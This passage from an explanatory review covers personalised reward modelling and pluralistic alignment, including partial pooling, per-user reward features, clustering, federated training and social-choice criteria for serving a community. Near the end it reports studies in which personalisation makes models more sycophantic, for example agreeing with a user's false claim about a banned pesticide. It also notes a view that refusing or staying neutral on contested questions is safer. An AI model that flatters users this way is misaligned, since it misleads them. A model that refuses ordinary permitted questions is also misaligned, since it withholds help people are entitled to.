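In a further experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 both the respondent's profile and statements based on the respondent's actual survey answers. The homogenisation rate rose from 81 to 93 per cent. They suggest that the statements reinforced the demographic signal, since values and demographics are related. But the statements gave the model true information about the individual, and they do not report whether its predictions became more accurate. If accuracy did improve, the model scored worse on this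 measure even though its predictions were better.

Without a profile, Qwen2.5-7B gave all 1,000 respondents the same answers and reached a correlation of 0.599, close to the 0.617 of Qwen2.5-72B, the best model with a profile. The correlations are similar because a model can score well by predicting which questions tend to get high answers and which get low ones. Most people rate the importance of friends near the same end of the scale, for example, so a model can do well on such questions without any information about the person. The survey also mixes four-point and ten-point scales. If the calculation uses the raw numbers, answers that simply fit the length of each scale would produce some correlation.

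Subtracting the group's centre from both the model's answers and the respondent's would remove most of this advantage. The correlation between the remainders would show whether the model can predict how a member differs from the rest of the group. A model that gave every member of the group the same answers would have an average correlation close to zero.

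## How much to fit the community and how much the member

A model needs data from a member to predict how they differ from the rest of the community, but a few choices are an unreliable guide. In a gardening community, for example, a member who has picked three long answers in a row may usually prefer short ones. Partial pooling combines the member's own record, which may be mostly noise, with the community's average, which leaves out whatever is particular to the member.

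### The partial-pooling weight

Suppose the forum's average taste on some scale, such as the ideal amount of detail, is a known number μ. Members' tastes vary around μ with variance τ². (This τ is unrelated to the penalty strength in preference tuning.) The developer has n observations of one member, each equal to that member's taste θ plus independent noise of variance σ². The average of these observations, ȳ, estimates θ with mean squared error σ²/n.

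A mixed estimate gives the member's record a weight w and the community the rest:

estimate = w ȳ + (1 − w) μ

Averaged over members, its squared error is

w² σ²/n + (1 − w)² τ²

The first term is the noise that comes in with the member's record. The second is the individuality that the estimate leaves out. The sum is smallest where its slope in w is zero, which requires w σ²/n = (1 − w) τ². Solving for w gives

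w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

and the remaining error is (1 − w) τ². The table uses τ² = 1 and σ² = 9.

| Observations of the member (n) | Weight on the member's record (w) | Error using only the community's average | Error using only the member's record | Error with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 81 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

With three observations, fitting only the member gives three times the error of ignoring the member. The two approaches have equal error at n = σ²/τ², here nine observations. Compared with the better of the two, partial pooling helps most at that point, where it halves the error. At 81 observations, it makes little difference.

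Noise raises the crossover, so a developer needs more observations when members are inattentive or the answers compared are nearly alike. The crossover is lower when members differ more from each other. In a like-minded community with τ² = 0.25, it would be 36 observations, and many members would never provide that many. Knowing a community's name reduces τ² only by the variance between communities, which was 4 per cent for the two gardening forums, so it would barely change the crossover.

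On the original forum, where the six have a reward difference of +1.5 and the four have −3, τ² is 4.86. Near the true value, one choice between a brief and a full answer has noise of about 1 / (p(1 − p)), which is 6.7 for one of the six and 22 for one of the four. The crossover is therefore between one and five choices. This estimate is rough because the approximation is poor for so few choices. It is low because the camps are far apart and length is the only preference considered.

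The average error in the table also doesn't show which members gain. At n = 3, a member whose taste is u standard deviations from the mean has an expected error of 0.19 + 0.56u². For a member exactly at the mean, the error is 0.19, slightly worse than the zero error from using the community's average. For a member three standard deviations out, it is 5.25, against 3 from the member's own record. If tastes follow a normal distribution, nearly half the members would do a little better with the community's average, and about 2.5 per cent, those with the most unusual tastes, would do better with only their own data.

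In practice, the developer has to estimate μ, σ² and τ² as well. The variance of members' averages is τ² + σ²/n, so subtracting the estimate of σ²/n from the observed variance gives an estimate of τ². Ten members are too few to estimate τ² well.

### Shrinking each rater's scale

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this weight to 1,394 participants in PRISM, who had scored answers from 0 to 100. People use such a scale differently: one gives 90 to anything decent, another rarely goes above 60. The method starts from a single reward model trained on everybody's pooled preferences. For each person it then fits a straight line from the model's reward to that person's scores:

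score = α × reward + β

Here β is the person's baseline and α, the slope, is the number of points that one unit of reward is worth to them. The method next estimates how much α truly varies between people by taking the variance of the fitted slopes and subtracting their average sampling variance. It then uses the partial-pooling weight to pull each slope towards the population average, and does the same for the baselines.

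Suppose the average slope is 12 and τ² is 16. A gardener with few ratings has a fitted slope of 20 with a sampling variance of 48. The weight is 16 / (16 + 48) = 0.25, so the adjusted slope is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 12 = 14. A second gardener has the same fitted slope from many more ratings, with a sampling variance of 4, so the weight is 0.8 and the adjusted slope is 18.4.

One common line for everybody predicted people's scores on new answers with a root-mean-square error of 25.5 points, compared with 23.7 for separate lines and 23.3 for the adjusted lines. The crossover appeared here too. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common line, while the adjusted lines overtook it at five. At around three ratings, the adjusted lines did worse than the common one, which could not happen on average if the variances were known. Three ratings are probably too few to estimate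 them. Overall, Raj found that the adjustment improved predictions for 72 per cent of people and worsened them for 28 per cent.

Adjusting only the baselines reduced the error by 7.5 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent for the full method, so the method mainly learned how generously each person marks. It cannot change which of two answers a person is predicted to prefer, because a rising line keeps the rewards in the same order. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3 per cent with or without it. Applied to the gardeners, it would still recommend the same answer to all ten. Better-scaled scores may help where training uses the size of a reward gap, but a model can give two gardeners different answers only if it allows for differences in what they value.

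Raj also checked whether demographics explained the lines. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically reliable effect, and it explained 1.8 per cent of the variance in baselines.

### Shared features with personal weights

The most direct way to let members value different things is to train a separate reward model for each member, using only that member's record. At the other extreme, a developer can train one reward model on everybody's pairs and put a user identifier before each prompt. Members then share the whole model, which has to learn from the identifiers that they differ.

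Li and colleagues' training loss, which goes with the user embeddings described earlier, mixes two predictions of every choice:

loss = −a log P(choice, given this user) − (1 − a) log P(choice, given a generic user)

The second term trains the model to predict the choice without knowing who made it, as a pooled model does. The developer chooses one value of a for all members, whether they have three recorded choices or 3,000, so a is not a partial-pooling weight.

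Shenfeld and colleagues' weighted sum of base rewards is a further possibility, and two other groups have studied the same structure. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, build it as follows:

1. They replace the final layer of a language model with one that outputs several numbers, the features of an answer.
2. They train on pairs labelled with each rater's identifier. Training adjusts the features, which all raters share, together with a set of weights for each rater, so that the weighted sums predict the raters' choices.
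3. For a new member, they freeze the features. For every pair the member judges, they subtract the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's.
4. They fit the member's weights to these differences by logistic regression, a standard method with a single best solution.

Suppose two of the features happen to measure detail and brevity, and the full answer on roses has 2 units more detail and 3 units less brevity than the brief one. A gardener with weights of 2.1 on detail and 0.4 on brevity has a reward difference of 4.2 − 1.2 = 3 in favour of the full answer. Another gardener, with weights of 0.6 and 0.9, has a difference of 1.2 − 2.7 = −1.5 and so prefers the brief one. The members share every parameter of the language model and differ only in these weights. If the developer also penalises the distance between each member's weights and the members' average, the weights of a newcomer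 who has made few choices stay near that average, which is partial pooling in several dimensions.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated users who had no part in the training. Each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. With ten choices from each new user, the method predicted about 70 per cent of their other choices, and it adapted well with 30 choices. As a control, they took a reward model trained without user identifiers and refitted only its last layer to each new user, which did not improve its performance. A model trained on pooled, anonymous choices may therefore lose the distinctions it would need to adapt to individuals later, even if it has plenty of data.

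They also worked out how the number of raters and the number of examples from each affect the reliability of training. With m raters and n examples from each, the key term in their bound is

(variance within raters / n + variance between raters) / m

More examples per rater reduce only the first part. Suppose the variances are 9 and 1 and the developer can collect 900 comparisons. Thirty raters with 30 comparisons each give (0.3 + 1) / 30 = 0.043, and 900 raters with one each give 0.011, so the bound is lowest with a single comparison per rater. But the bound measures how closely performance on the training data tracks performance on the population, and a developer also needs to learn which features people differ on. One comparison per person gives little evidence of that, as Chidambaram and colleagues' impossibility result for anonymous choices illustrates.

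*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) splits the uncertainty in its estimates into two parts. The part from the shared features shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, while the part from a member's personal weights shrinks only with that member's own comparisons. The second part depends on the number of weights, which is small, and not on the size of the language model's internal representation. The paper's guarantee requires members' weights to vary in every direction. If the gardeners in the training data all liked the same tone, for example, the model could not learn how to serve a newcomer who likes a different one.

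### Types of member

Partial pooling moves an uncertain estimate towards the community's average, which is sensible when most members are near that average. In the original forum, however, no gardener is near the average difference of −0.3. If the developer knows that the forum has two camps, a newcomer's choices can show which one they belong to. Before the newcomer makes any choices, there is a 40 per cent chance that they belong to the camp of four that prefers full answers. Picking the full answer once raises this to 78 per cent, and picking it again raises it to 95 per cent, so the developer then knows nearly as much about this preference as they would from a long record.

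Clustering relies on this. A model for a cluster learns from all its members' comparisons, so it has little noise, but its error for each member depends on how far they are from the cluster's centre. Suppose clustering reduces the variance in the first table from 1 to 0.25. If the developer put everyone in the right cluster, a well-estimated cluster model would have an error of about 0.25 whatever a member's n, which is lower than the error from partial pooling at nine observations. Members who have made few choices are the hardest to assign to the right cluster.

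Several methods assign users to groups less rigidly. PAL describes each user as a mixture of a few prototypes, so a gardener can be 70 per cent one type and 30 per cent another. Variational preference learning (VPL) uses one network to turn a user's past comparisons into a short vector, and another to score answers given that vector. Training penalises vectors that stray from a common starting distribution, so when there is little evidence about a user, their vector should stay close to it. PROPER adapts a model in stages, first to the population, then to groups and finally to the individual user.

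*P-GenRM* combines a user's own record with those of similar users when it scores an answer. It generates several scoring schemes from the user's history and averages their scores, then adds the average of the scores it infers from the similar users' preferences. The reported benefit of this step is about 3 per cent. The two averages count equally however long the user's history is, although in the simple model above equal weights are right only at the crossover.

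Clusters can also be used in the reinforcement-learning stage. GRPO, a common method, generates a set of answers to a prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the average for that set. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each answer's reward with the running average for the user's preference cluster. An answer with a reward of 0.4 is reinforced for a hard-to-please cluster that averages 0.3, but not for one that averages 0.8. On a test of predicting which of four films a user watched next, accuracy rose from 63.8 to 65.8 per cent. The method requires knowing each user's cluster beforehand.

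### A starting point that adapts quickly

A developer can also train a shared model mainly as a starting point for each member. Partial pooling then happens through early stopping. Take the simple model again and start the estimate at μ. Each step of gradient descent on half the summed squared error, with step size s, multiplies the gap between the estimate and the member's own average by 1 − sn. After k steps, the member's record has a weight of

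1 − (1 − sn)^k

With n = 3 and s = 1/12, one step gives a weight of 0.25, which is the best value in the table. Ten steps give a weight of 0.94, which fits mostly noise. The quality of the result depends on the starting point and the number of steps.

Meta-learning chooses the starting point by simulating adaptation to individual users during training. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of two base rewards. For each user in a training batch, the method starts from common weights and adjusts them by one step on a tenth of that user's comparisons. It then measures the error of the adjusted weights on the other nine tenths, and changes the common weights and the base rewards to reduce this error, giving more weight to users with large errors. A new user's weights start from the common weights and need only about one step of adjustment.

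Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, studied federated learning, which keeps each member's comparisons on that member's device. In every round, a server sends the current model to a few members, their devices train it briefly on local data, and the server averages the results. Finally, each device tunes the shared model to its owner.

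Kim and colleagues simulated 40 members in four equal groups, defined by whether members liked elementary or PhD-level answers and whether they liked humour. The shared model predicted 50.4 per cent of choices, no better than chance. After ten local training steps, it reached 93.5 per cent, slightly more than models trained separately for each true group. A conventional pooled model given the same ten steps reached only 52.2 per cent. Kim and colleagues explain that every member's device has to learn to recognise humour, whether or not its owner likes it. Averaging reinforces this shared skill while the opposite preferences cancel out, so the shared model can be a good starting point for local training even if it suits no member.

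When two groups had 15 members each and two had five, the likes and dislikes no longer cancelled. The shared model favoured the large groups and scored 61.8 per cent after ten local steps. Sampling all four groups equally in each round raised this to 92.4 per cent. In practice the groups would not be known in advance, so Kim and colleagues' method, FedGD, first finds them. It trains several models in parallel and repeatedly assigns each member to the one that best predicts their choices, then trains a single new model with balanced sampling.

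However, doubling the length of training removed most of the problem. The uncorrected model then reached 90.6 per cent after ten steps and slightly overtook FedGD after 80, so the correction saves time more than it improves the final result. For 34 real annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts, final accuracy was 63.0 per cent without the correction and 64.4 with it, a difference of 24 out of 1,700 test choices in a single training run. Two larger base models also gained between 0.9 and 1.8 points.

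### Comparisons between the methods

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight approaches on three datasets. The first, P-SOUPS, has six simulated users with opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. The second has judgements of Reddit summaries by five real annotators. The third, PersonalLLM, uses eight existing reward models as its users. Dong and colleagues also measured how often each user's choice matched the majority's. The table gives accuracies for the largest training sets.

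| | P-SOUPS (%) | Reddit summaries (%) | PersonalLLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' agreement with the majority | 51–59 | 81–87 | 33–93 |
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51 | 65 | 62 |
| Pooled model | 49 | 64 | 74 |
| One model with user identifiers | 50 | 61 | 72 |
| Similar past choices added to the prompt | 48 | 49 | 51 |
| VPL | 62 | 64 | 74 |
| GPO, a form of meta-learning | 51 | 59 | 81 |
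| Separate model for each user | 80 | 62 | 86 |
| Li and colleagues' mixed loss | 86 | 68 | 88 |

On P-SOUPS, where majority labels are almost no guide to any user's preferences, the pooled model was useless. Identifiers did not help there either, although in Orlikowski and colleagues' work an identifier alone improved predictions for known raters. The identifier model and Li and colleagues' method differed by 36 points, the largest effect of the choice of method that Dong and colleagues report.

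Separate models were a strong baseline, and sharing improved on them by at most 6 points. The partial-pooling formula predicts that separate models will do well here, because each user had given thousands of judgements, far more than an ordinary member would. The formula also predicts that sharing will help most when data are scarce, but on all three datasets the mixed loss did better relative to separate models with the most data than with the least. With 1,000 examples on P-SOUPS, separate models reached 74 per cent and the mixed loss only 55. One possible reason is that the shared model must first learn to tell users apart, which takes data. The simulated users on P-SOUPS also have opposite preferences, so pulling them towards their average makes little sense.

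Sharing can make predictions worse for an unusual member, as it did for the PersonalLLM user who agreed with the majority only 33 per cent of the time. The pooled model predicted 35 per cent of this user's choices, a model trained with the mixed loss 57 per cent and a separate model 71 per cent. Six of the other seven users did better with the mixed loss than with a separate model. VPL's reported accuracies match the pooled model's for all eight users, so VPL may have learned to ignore its user vector.

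GPO learns from many users how to predict further choices from a few examples. It did much better for new users than its figures in the table suggest. With 30 comparisons from a new PersonalLLM user, it reached 83 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the pooled model, 73 per cent for using the model of the most similar existing user, and 85 per cent for a separate model trained on the new user's full data.

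Dong and colleagues warn that personalisation can reduce performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20 per cent. Their initial reward model picked the better answer in 92 per cent of safety pairs and 84 per cent of reasoning pairs. After they tuned it to individual P-SOUPS users, those scores fell by 10 and 7 points, to 82 and 77. The only 20-point loss for the individual models was on ordinary chat. The pooled model lost more, falling to 70 on safety and 58 on reasoning, so fitting individuals cannot be the main cause. Training on narrow or contradictory preferences seems a better explanation, and it would be a reason to keep general safety data in the training mix, whichever way the developer personalises.

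All these results come from Llama 2, a 2023 model, and a newer model may make better use of past choices in its prompt. The more serious limitation is that two of the three datasets use simulated users who never contradict themselves. This makes σ² close to zero and a member's own record look more valuable than it would with real people.

The gains are much smaller for real people. On the Reddit summaries, the best method beat the pooled model by 4 percentage points. The pooled model scored 64 per cent, whereas always predicting the majority's choice would have scored between 81 and 87 per cent, though each annotator's own vote counts towards that majority. The pooled model's errors therefore seem to come much more from predicting the shared judgement poorly than from ignoring how the five annotators differ.

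Cai and colleagues compared methods on 1,287 PRISM participants, with about six conversations from each. The pooled model predicted 64.4 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 64.3 for VPL, 64.2 for GPO, 61.5 for PAL and 63.0 for LoRe, which gives each user personal weights on shared base rewards. The team's own meta-learning method reached 64.9 per cent with features from the first version of the pretrained reward model and 65.3 with features from a newer version, so part of its lead over the pooled model at 65.3 comes from better features. When they trained each user's weights without meta-learning, accuracy fell to 63.1 per cent, below the pooled model. These participants are probably near the first row of the partial-pooling table, where using a member's own data makes predictions worse unless something keeps the estimate close to the average.

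Cai and colleagues also report better results for the users whom the models served worst, but these figures are easy to misread. Their method was right 38 per cent of the time for the worst-served tenth of participants. If it had been 65 per cent accurate for every participant, and each had ten test pairs, the unluckiest tenth would still have averaged about 37 per cent.

A small gain in accuracy could mean that PRISM's participants have similar tastes, that six conversations are too few to reveal their differences, or that the pooled model is already near the noise ceiling. The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any predictor could reach, given that people do not always repeat their own choices. Dong and colleagues have no repeated judgements in their datasets, so they assume that human consistency is at most about 90 per cent, a figure they take from the standards for reliable survey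 scales. Researchers could estimate σ² directly by asking the same members to judge some pairs twice. They could then calculate how many choices a member must make before their own record deserves as much weight as the community's.

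## What it means for one model to serve a community

A developer who knew how satisfied every member would be with every answer would still have to decide what a single model should aim for. Wu and Bodhwani point out that representing people's differences does not settle what a system should do about them. Weighting views by how many people hold them, seeking consensus, choosing at random and letting users choose reflect different priorities.

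### Five criteria applied to the forum

Suppose each gardener gives every answer a satisfaction score from 0 to 10, and a given score means the same for everyone. The six who like brevity give the brief answer 10, the full one 0 and a medium-length compromise 5. The four who prefer full answers give the same three answers 0, 10 and 7. A model could also choose at random, writing a brief answer 60 per cent of the time and a full one 40 per cent, whoever is asking. Or it could tailor its answers so that each gardener gets their favourite.

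| Policy | Score for each of the six | Score for each of the four | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Full answer | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Compromise | 5 | 7 | 5.8 | 5 |
| 60/40 lottery (expected scores) | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Tailored answers | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10 |

If everybody must get the same treatment, the brief answer has the highest average satisfaction. The economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is a well-known argument for adding up satisfaction like this. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) explains that if a group's preferences meet the standard conditions for rational choice under risk, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its preferences must be a weighted sum of theirs. The weights need not be equal, though. If each of the four counted twice, the compromise would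 win, with an average of 6.1 against 4.3 for the brief answer.

A majority vote also selects the brief answer, which beats both the compromise and the full answer by six votes to four. Between two options, majority voting is the only rule based purely on members' choices that treats all members alike, favours neither option, never counts extra support against an option and lets one more vote break a tie. But it doesn't account for how much members care, so the brief answer would still win if the six who prefer it rated the compromise 9.9.

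The worst-off criterion favours the compromise, which gives nobody a score below 5. A mixture does even better. If the model writes the compromise five times in six and the brief answer otherwise, every gardener has an expected score of 5.8. However, this criterion ignores how many people hold each preference. With 99 gardeners who like brevity and one who wants full answers, it still ranks the compromise above the brief answer, although 99 people would lose 5 points each so that one person could gain 7.

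The lottery gives answers in proportion to members' views. Its average score is lower than the compromise's, but one can defend it with Nash welfare, which multiplies members' scores together and so penalises leaving anyone near zero. If the brief and full answers were the only options, a 60/40 lottery would maximise this product. But the compromise has a higher product than the lottery.

Proportionality has several meanings when members rank more than two answers. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how to replace many rankings with a few. Positional proportionality preserves the share of rankings that put an answer at or above each position and is always achievable. Pairwise proportionality preserves the share that put one answer above another. The paper guarantees this only under restrictions, for example when each member has an ideal answer length and likes answers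 less the further they are from it.

The remaining criterion, that no member should be worse off than with the generic model, depends on how good the generic model is for each member. If the generic model scores 4 with the six and 6 with the four, the compromise passes and the lottery fails. If it scores 6 and 3, the lottery passes and the compromise fails, although the generic model's average is 4.8 in both cases. The brief answer fails either way. Each member only has to compare two models, so members' scores need not share a scale. But several policies may pass, or none, so the criterion works better as a condition on the other criteria than as a target.

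### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, build the worst-off criterion into training, although they protect the worst-off group and not the worst-off member. The training objective is the standard one, with the lowest expected reward of any group in place of the single expected reward. The method works as follows:

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with a reward model for each.
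2. The program assigns each person to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's recorded choices.
3. It refits each reward model to its group's choices, then repeats the assignment until the groups settle.
4. During reinforcement learning, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward.

Identifying the best answer under an egalitarian criterion requires data that show which choices came from the same person. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person is not enough to identify that answer, but two per person can be enough under mild conditions.

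Preference comparisons determine only differences in reward, so adding a constant to one group's rewards fits the comparisons equally well but can change which group appears worst off. One solution is to measure each group's reward relative to the generic model's answers. If the lowest of these relative rewards is positive, no group is worse off than with the generic model.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on a group's loss when a model learns from a single pooled reward. The bound is larger for smaller groups and for groups with more distinctive preferences. They call this an impossibility result, but the loss is measured against a model tuned to that group alone, and a model trained with their own method also falls short of that standard when groups conflict. On the forum, members get 5 or 7 from the compromise and 10 from tailored answers.

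In the first experiment with MaxMin training, which used the small language model GPT-2, 80 per cent of simulated people wanted film reviews to be positive and 20 per cent wanted them to be short. Standard training produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin training produced short, positive ones. Neither group had to give anything up, because a review can easily be both positive and short. At least one group would have to give something up if one wanted a brief answer about roses and the other wanted a full one.

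Further tests used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 and pairs of user groups simulated by GPT-4. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices and 42 per cent of the minority's. For one pair of groups, the MaxMin model had win rates against the original Tulu 2 of 57.5 per cent in one group and 60 per cent in the other. A model trained on the ten-to-one pool had win rates of 55 and 45 per cent in the same two groups.

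The MaxMin model apparently learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so a fairer comparison is with a pooled model trained on an equal mix, which scored 56 and 52 per cent. Compared with that kind of pooled model, MaxMin training improved the lower of the two win rates by between 1 and 6 points across the three pairs of groups. With only 50 prompts, differences this small may be due to chance.

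### Matching the spread of preferences

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) aims for proportionality instead. It replaces the single reward model with an ensemble, a small set of reward models whose weights add up to 1. The ensemble is perfectly calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one answer equals the share of people who prefer it. Its error is the average squared difference between these two numbers across all pairs. On the forum, a reward model for brevity with a weight of 0.6 and one for fullness with a weight of 0.4 would have no error.

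Training does not require anyone's identity, but several people need to judge each pair so that the data contain a proportion.

Even a very large community needs only a few reward models. Suppose the developer could copy the preferences of k members picked at random. If a share p of the community prefers an answer, the share among these k members has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 members, the expected squared error would be at most 0.01, a typical discrepancy of at most 10 percentage points, whether the community had a thousand members or a million. Halpern and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form, in which the number of reward models needed is proportional to 1/ε for an error of ε.

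The proof shows that a good ensemble exists but not how to find it. Even with one prompt and exactly known shares, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In practice, Halpern and colleagues train the reward models one after another. The first learns the observed vote shares, and each later one learns from the errors that remain. They readjust all the weights after adding each model.

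On four datasets, between two and four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single model that always predicts the majority's choice. Such a model is easy to beat because it can only predict shares of 0 or 100 per cent. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts probabilities, and could match a 60/40 split on its own. The ensemble's advantage is that each of its reward models can be used to train a language model with definite preferences.

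The reward models in an ensemble need not match any member's tastes. Suppose half of a forum's members always want brief answers and the other half always want full ones. An ensemble could contain one reward model that scores brief answers higher for roses and full answers higher for slugs, and another that does the opposite. Calibration only compares answers to the same prompt, so this ensemble would match the 50/50 split exactly on both topics, even though neither reward model would suit anyone on the forum. Halpern and colleagues do not claim to recover people's true preferences.

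They also show how to remove reward models that disagree with the population far more often than the best achievable one does. This is meant to exclude extreme views, but the test cannot distinguish an extreme view from an unusual one. If nine in ten gardeners want brief answers, a reward model for the tenth disagrees with a random gardener about length 90 per cent of the time, while the majority's disagrees 10 per cent of the time. On the original forum the figures are 60 and 40 per cent, so the four in ten who disagree with the majority would probably keep their reward model.

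Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use the resulting language models. The system can show a user several answers or merge them into one, let the user pick a model, or draw a model at random according to the weights. Of these, only letting the user pick gives everyone on the forum 10. Drawing at random is the 60/40 lottery, which may be useful for creative writing but would irritate a gardener who wants the same style every time. Each additional model also requires more training and storage. For highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues think that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of the three methods.

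### Separate answers and shared answers

When each member asks privately, the criteria no longer conflict. Tailored answers have the highest average and minimum, and no member would prefer another policy. They are also proportional, since six gardeners in ten get brief answers. A pooled model cannot tailor its answers by itself, but a gardener can ask it to be brief. Gârbacea lists not having to repeat such instructions as one benefit of personalisation.

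Some tasks need one answer for everyone. A moderation rule either allows members to advertise plants for sale or forbids it, and everyone who reads a public thread sees the same reply. In these cases the developer has to choose between the criteria, unless an option suits both sides. For example, a reply could begin with a two-sentence answer and give the reasons underneath, which both sides might score 8 or 9.

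Members can also take turns across a series of shared answers. If the forum writes ten pinned guides, six can be brief and four full. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a principle from election theory that supports this division. Under this principle, called proportionality for solid coalitions, a group of voters who agree on their preferred candidates should get seats in proportion to the group's size. The four gardeners would therefore get four of the ten guides.

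A private answer can also affect other people. When a gardener asks how to spray a pesticide, the neighbours have an interest in the answer too, because the spray may harm them.

### The case for individual preferences

Gârbacea argues in her position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML that models should learn individual preferences within fixed safety limits. Her argument has roughly these premises:

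- People differ in what they find helpful, and many of these differences are legitimate, not errors.
- No method of combining differing preferences into one signal is neutral between values.
- Current training favours majority tastes, so someone with unusual tastes in tone, detail and formality loses on all three.
- Developers can learn and store individual preferences at an acceptable cost.
- Personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making the majority worse off.
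- Fixed limits can keep the risks manageable.

The argument is strongest for matters of style, such as the forum's dispute about length. Gârbacea answers the objection that most users are already satisfied by saying that these users have never tried a personalised model, and that high average satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how much personalisation would help. She also cites a system that serves thousands of small personal add-ons to a model from a single graphics processor. This addresses the demand for computing power better than the shortage of data, since many members leave too few choices to learn from.

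Whether tailoring harms the majority depends on how accurately the model infers each member's preferences. Moving from brief answers to tailored ones raises the four gardeners' score from 0 to 10 and leaves the six at 10. But a model that infers the wrong preferences for one of the six from a few unrepresentative choices will serve that gardener worse than before. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15 to 30 per cent over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the gain community-level models could have achieved. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes conflicting results, including a study in which non-personalised models often matched or beat personalised ones.

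### What Arrow's theorem shows

Gârbacea cites a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to support the claim that no way of combining preferences is neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that the theorem concerns procedures that turn individual preferences into one collective ordering. The procedure must produce a consistent ranking from any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B. Its order of A and B must also depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all these conditions.

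Tailored answers need no collective ranking, so the theorem has no bearing on whether they are better. It shows that every non-dictatorial procedure breaks at least one condition in some cases, not that a collective ranking must be bad. The Borda count, for instance, lets a third answer change the order of two others, as the padded answer did in the gardeners' comparisons. On the forum, majority voting produces a consistent ranking, with the brief answer first, the compromise second and the full answer last, because members' preferences all follow the same scale of length.

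Arrow's theorem uses only rankings. If satisfaction scores are comparable between people, averaging them meets the conditions corresponding to Arrow's without a dictator. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that later theorists have studied numerical preferences, approvals and grades as well as rankings.

Gârbacea concedes that Arrow's conditions "do not transfer directly" to reward models, and says she uses the theorem as conceptual motivation. She is right that combining preferences always involves a value choice, but the forum's table shows this without the theorem. In her conclusion, she refers to "the impossibility of principled preference aggregation", which Arrow did not prove. There can be good reasons for choosing the average or the worst-off criterion even though no procedure meets all of his conditions.

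Gârbacea's own proposal also faces the problem of collective choice, because her safety limits apply to everyone. She would let users freely personalise style, tone, length and level of expertise. Value-laden topics and vulnerable users would require safeguards, while factual accuracy and the prevention of harm to third parties would remain universal requirements. Someone has to decide what belongs in each category, and she suggests open deliberation and a right to contest the result. Wu and Bodhwani add that developers should report who sets such limits and whether the limits suppress some populations' views more than others'.

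### Isolation, privacy and shared standards

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues set out the risks of fitting models to individuals, but they also expect personalisation to help some people, such as speakers of minority dialects. They recommend that the law set the outer limits on personalisation, that each developer be allowed to set narrower ones, and that users be free to adapt the model within both.

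One of their main concerns is that personalisation could isolate people in their own views. A model that learns which opinions a person likes may repeat them, and the person's approval then teaches it to do so more often. Across a society, this could increase polarisation. When they wrote, the evidence came mostly from social media and recommender systems.

Later studies examined language models directly, with mixed results. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that giving models a stored profile of the user was associated with more sycophancy, or excessive agreement. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, and earlier conversations with the user did not have this effect on GPT-5.1. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that the effect of personalisation on a model's independence of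 judgement depends on the model's role. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) raises the possibility that personalised models both persuade users and give way to them more easily, which could form an echo chamber around each person.

Whether personalisation harms a user depends largely on what the model adapts. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that remember their users, distinguishes between accepting a user's false statement, confirming a memory that is not in the assistant's records, and deferring to a user's exaggerated claims about values. Giving a gardener shorter answers involves none of these failures, but a model that has learned to agree with the gardener that a banned pesticide is harmless is accepting a false statement.

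Even a model that adapts only its style raises privacy concerns, because it needs a record of the person's choices. Gârbacea acknowledges that a system may infer someone's politics, health or finances from apparently harmless preferences. Kirk and colleagues add that the data could expose people to profiling and security breaches.

Another objection is that personalisation weakens shared standards. If a model behaves differently for every user, auditors cannot easily tell whether it treats people fairly. Gârbacea replies that fixed limits on accuracy and safety preserve the standards that matter most. She also warns of the opposite danger, citing a study in which nearly 70 per cent more essays stayed neutral on contested questions after extensive use of a language model. She blames aggregated training for this, although other parts of training could also make a model cautious.

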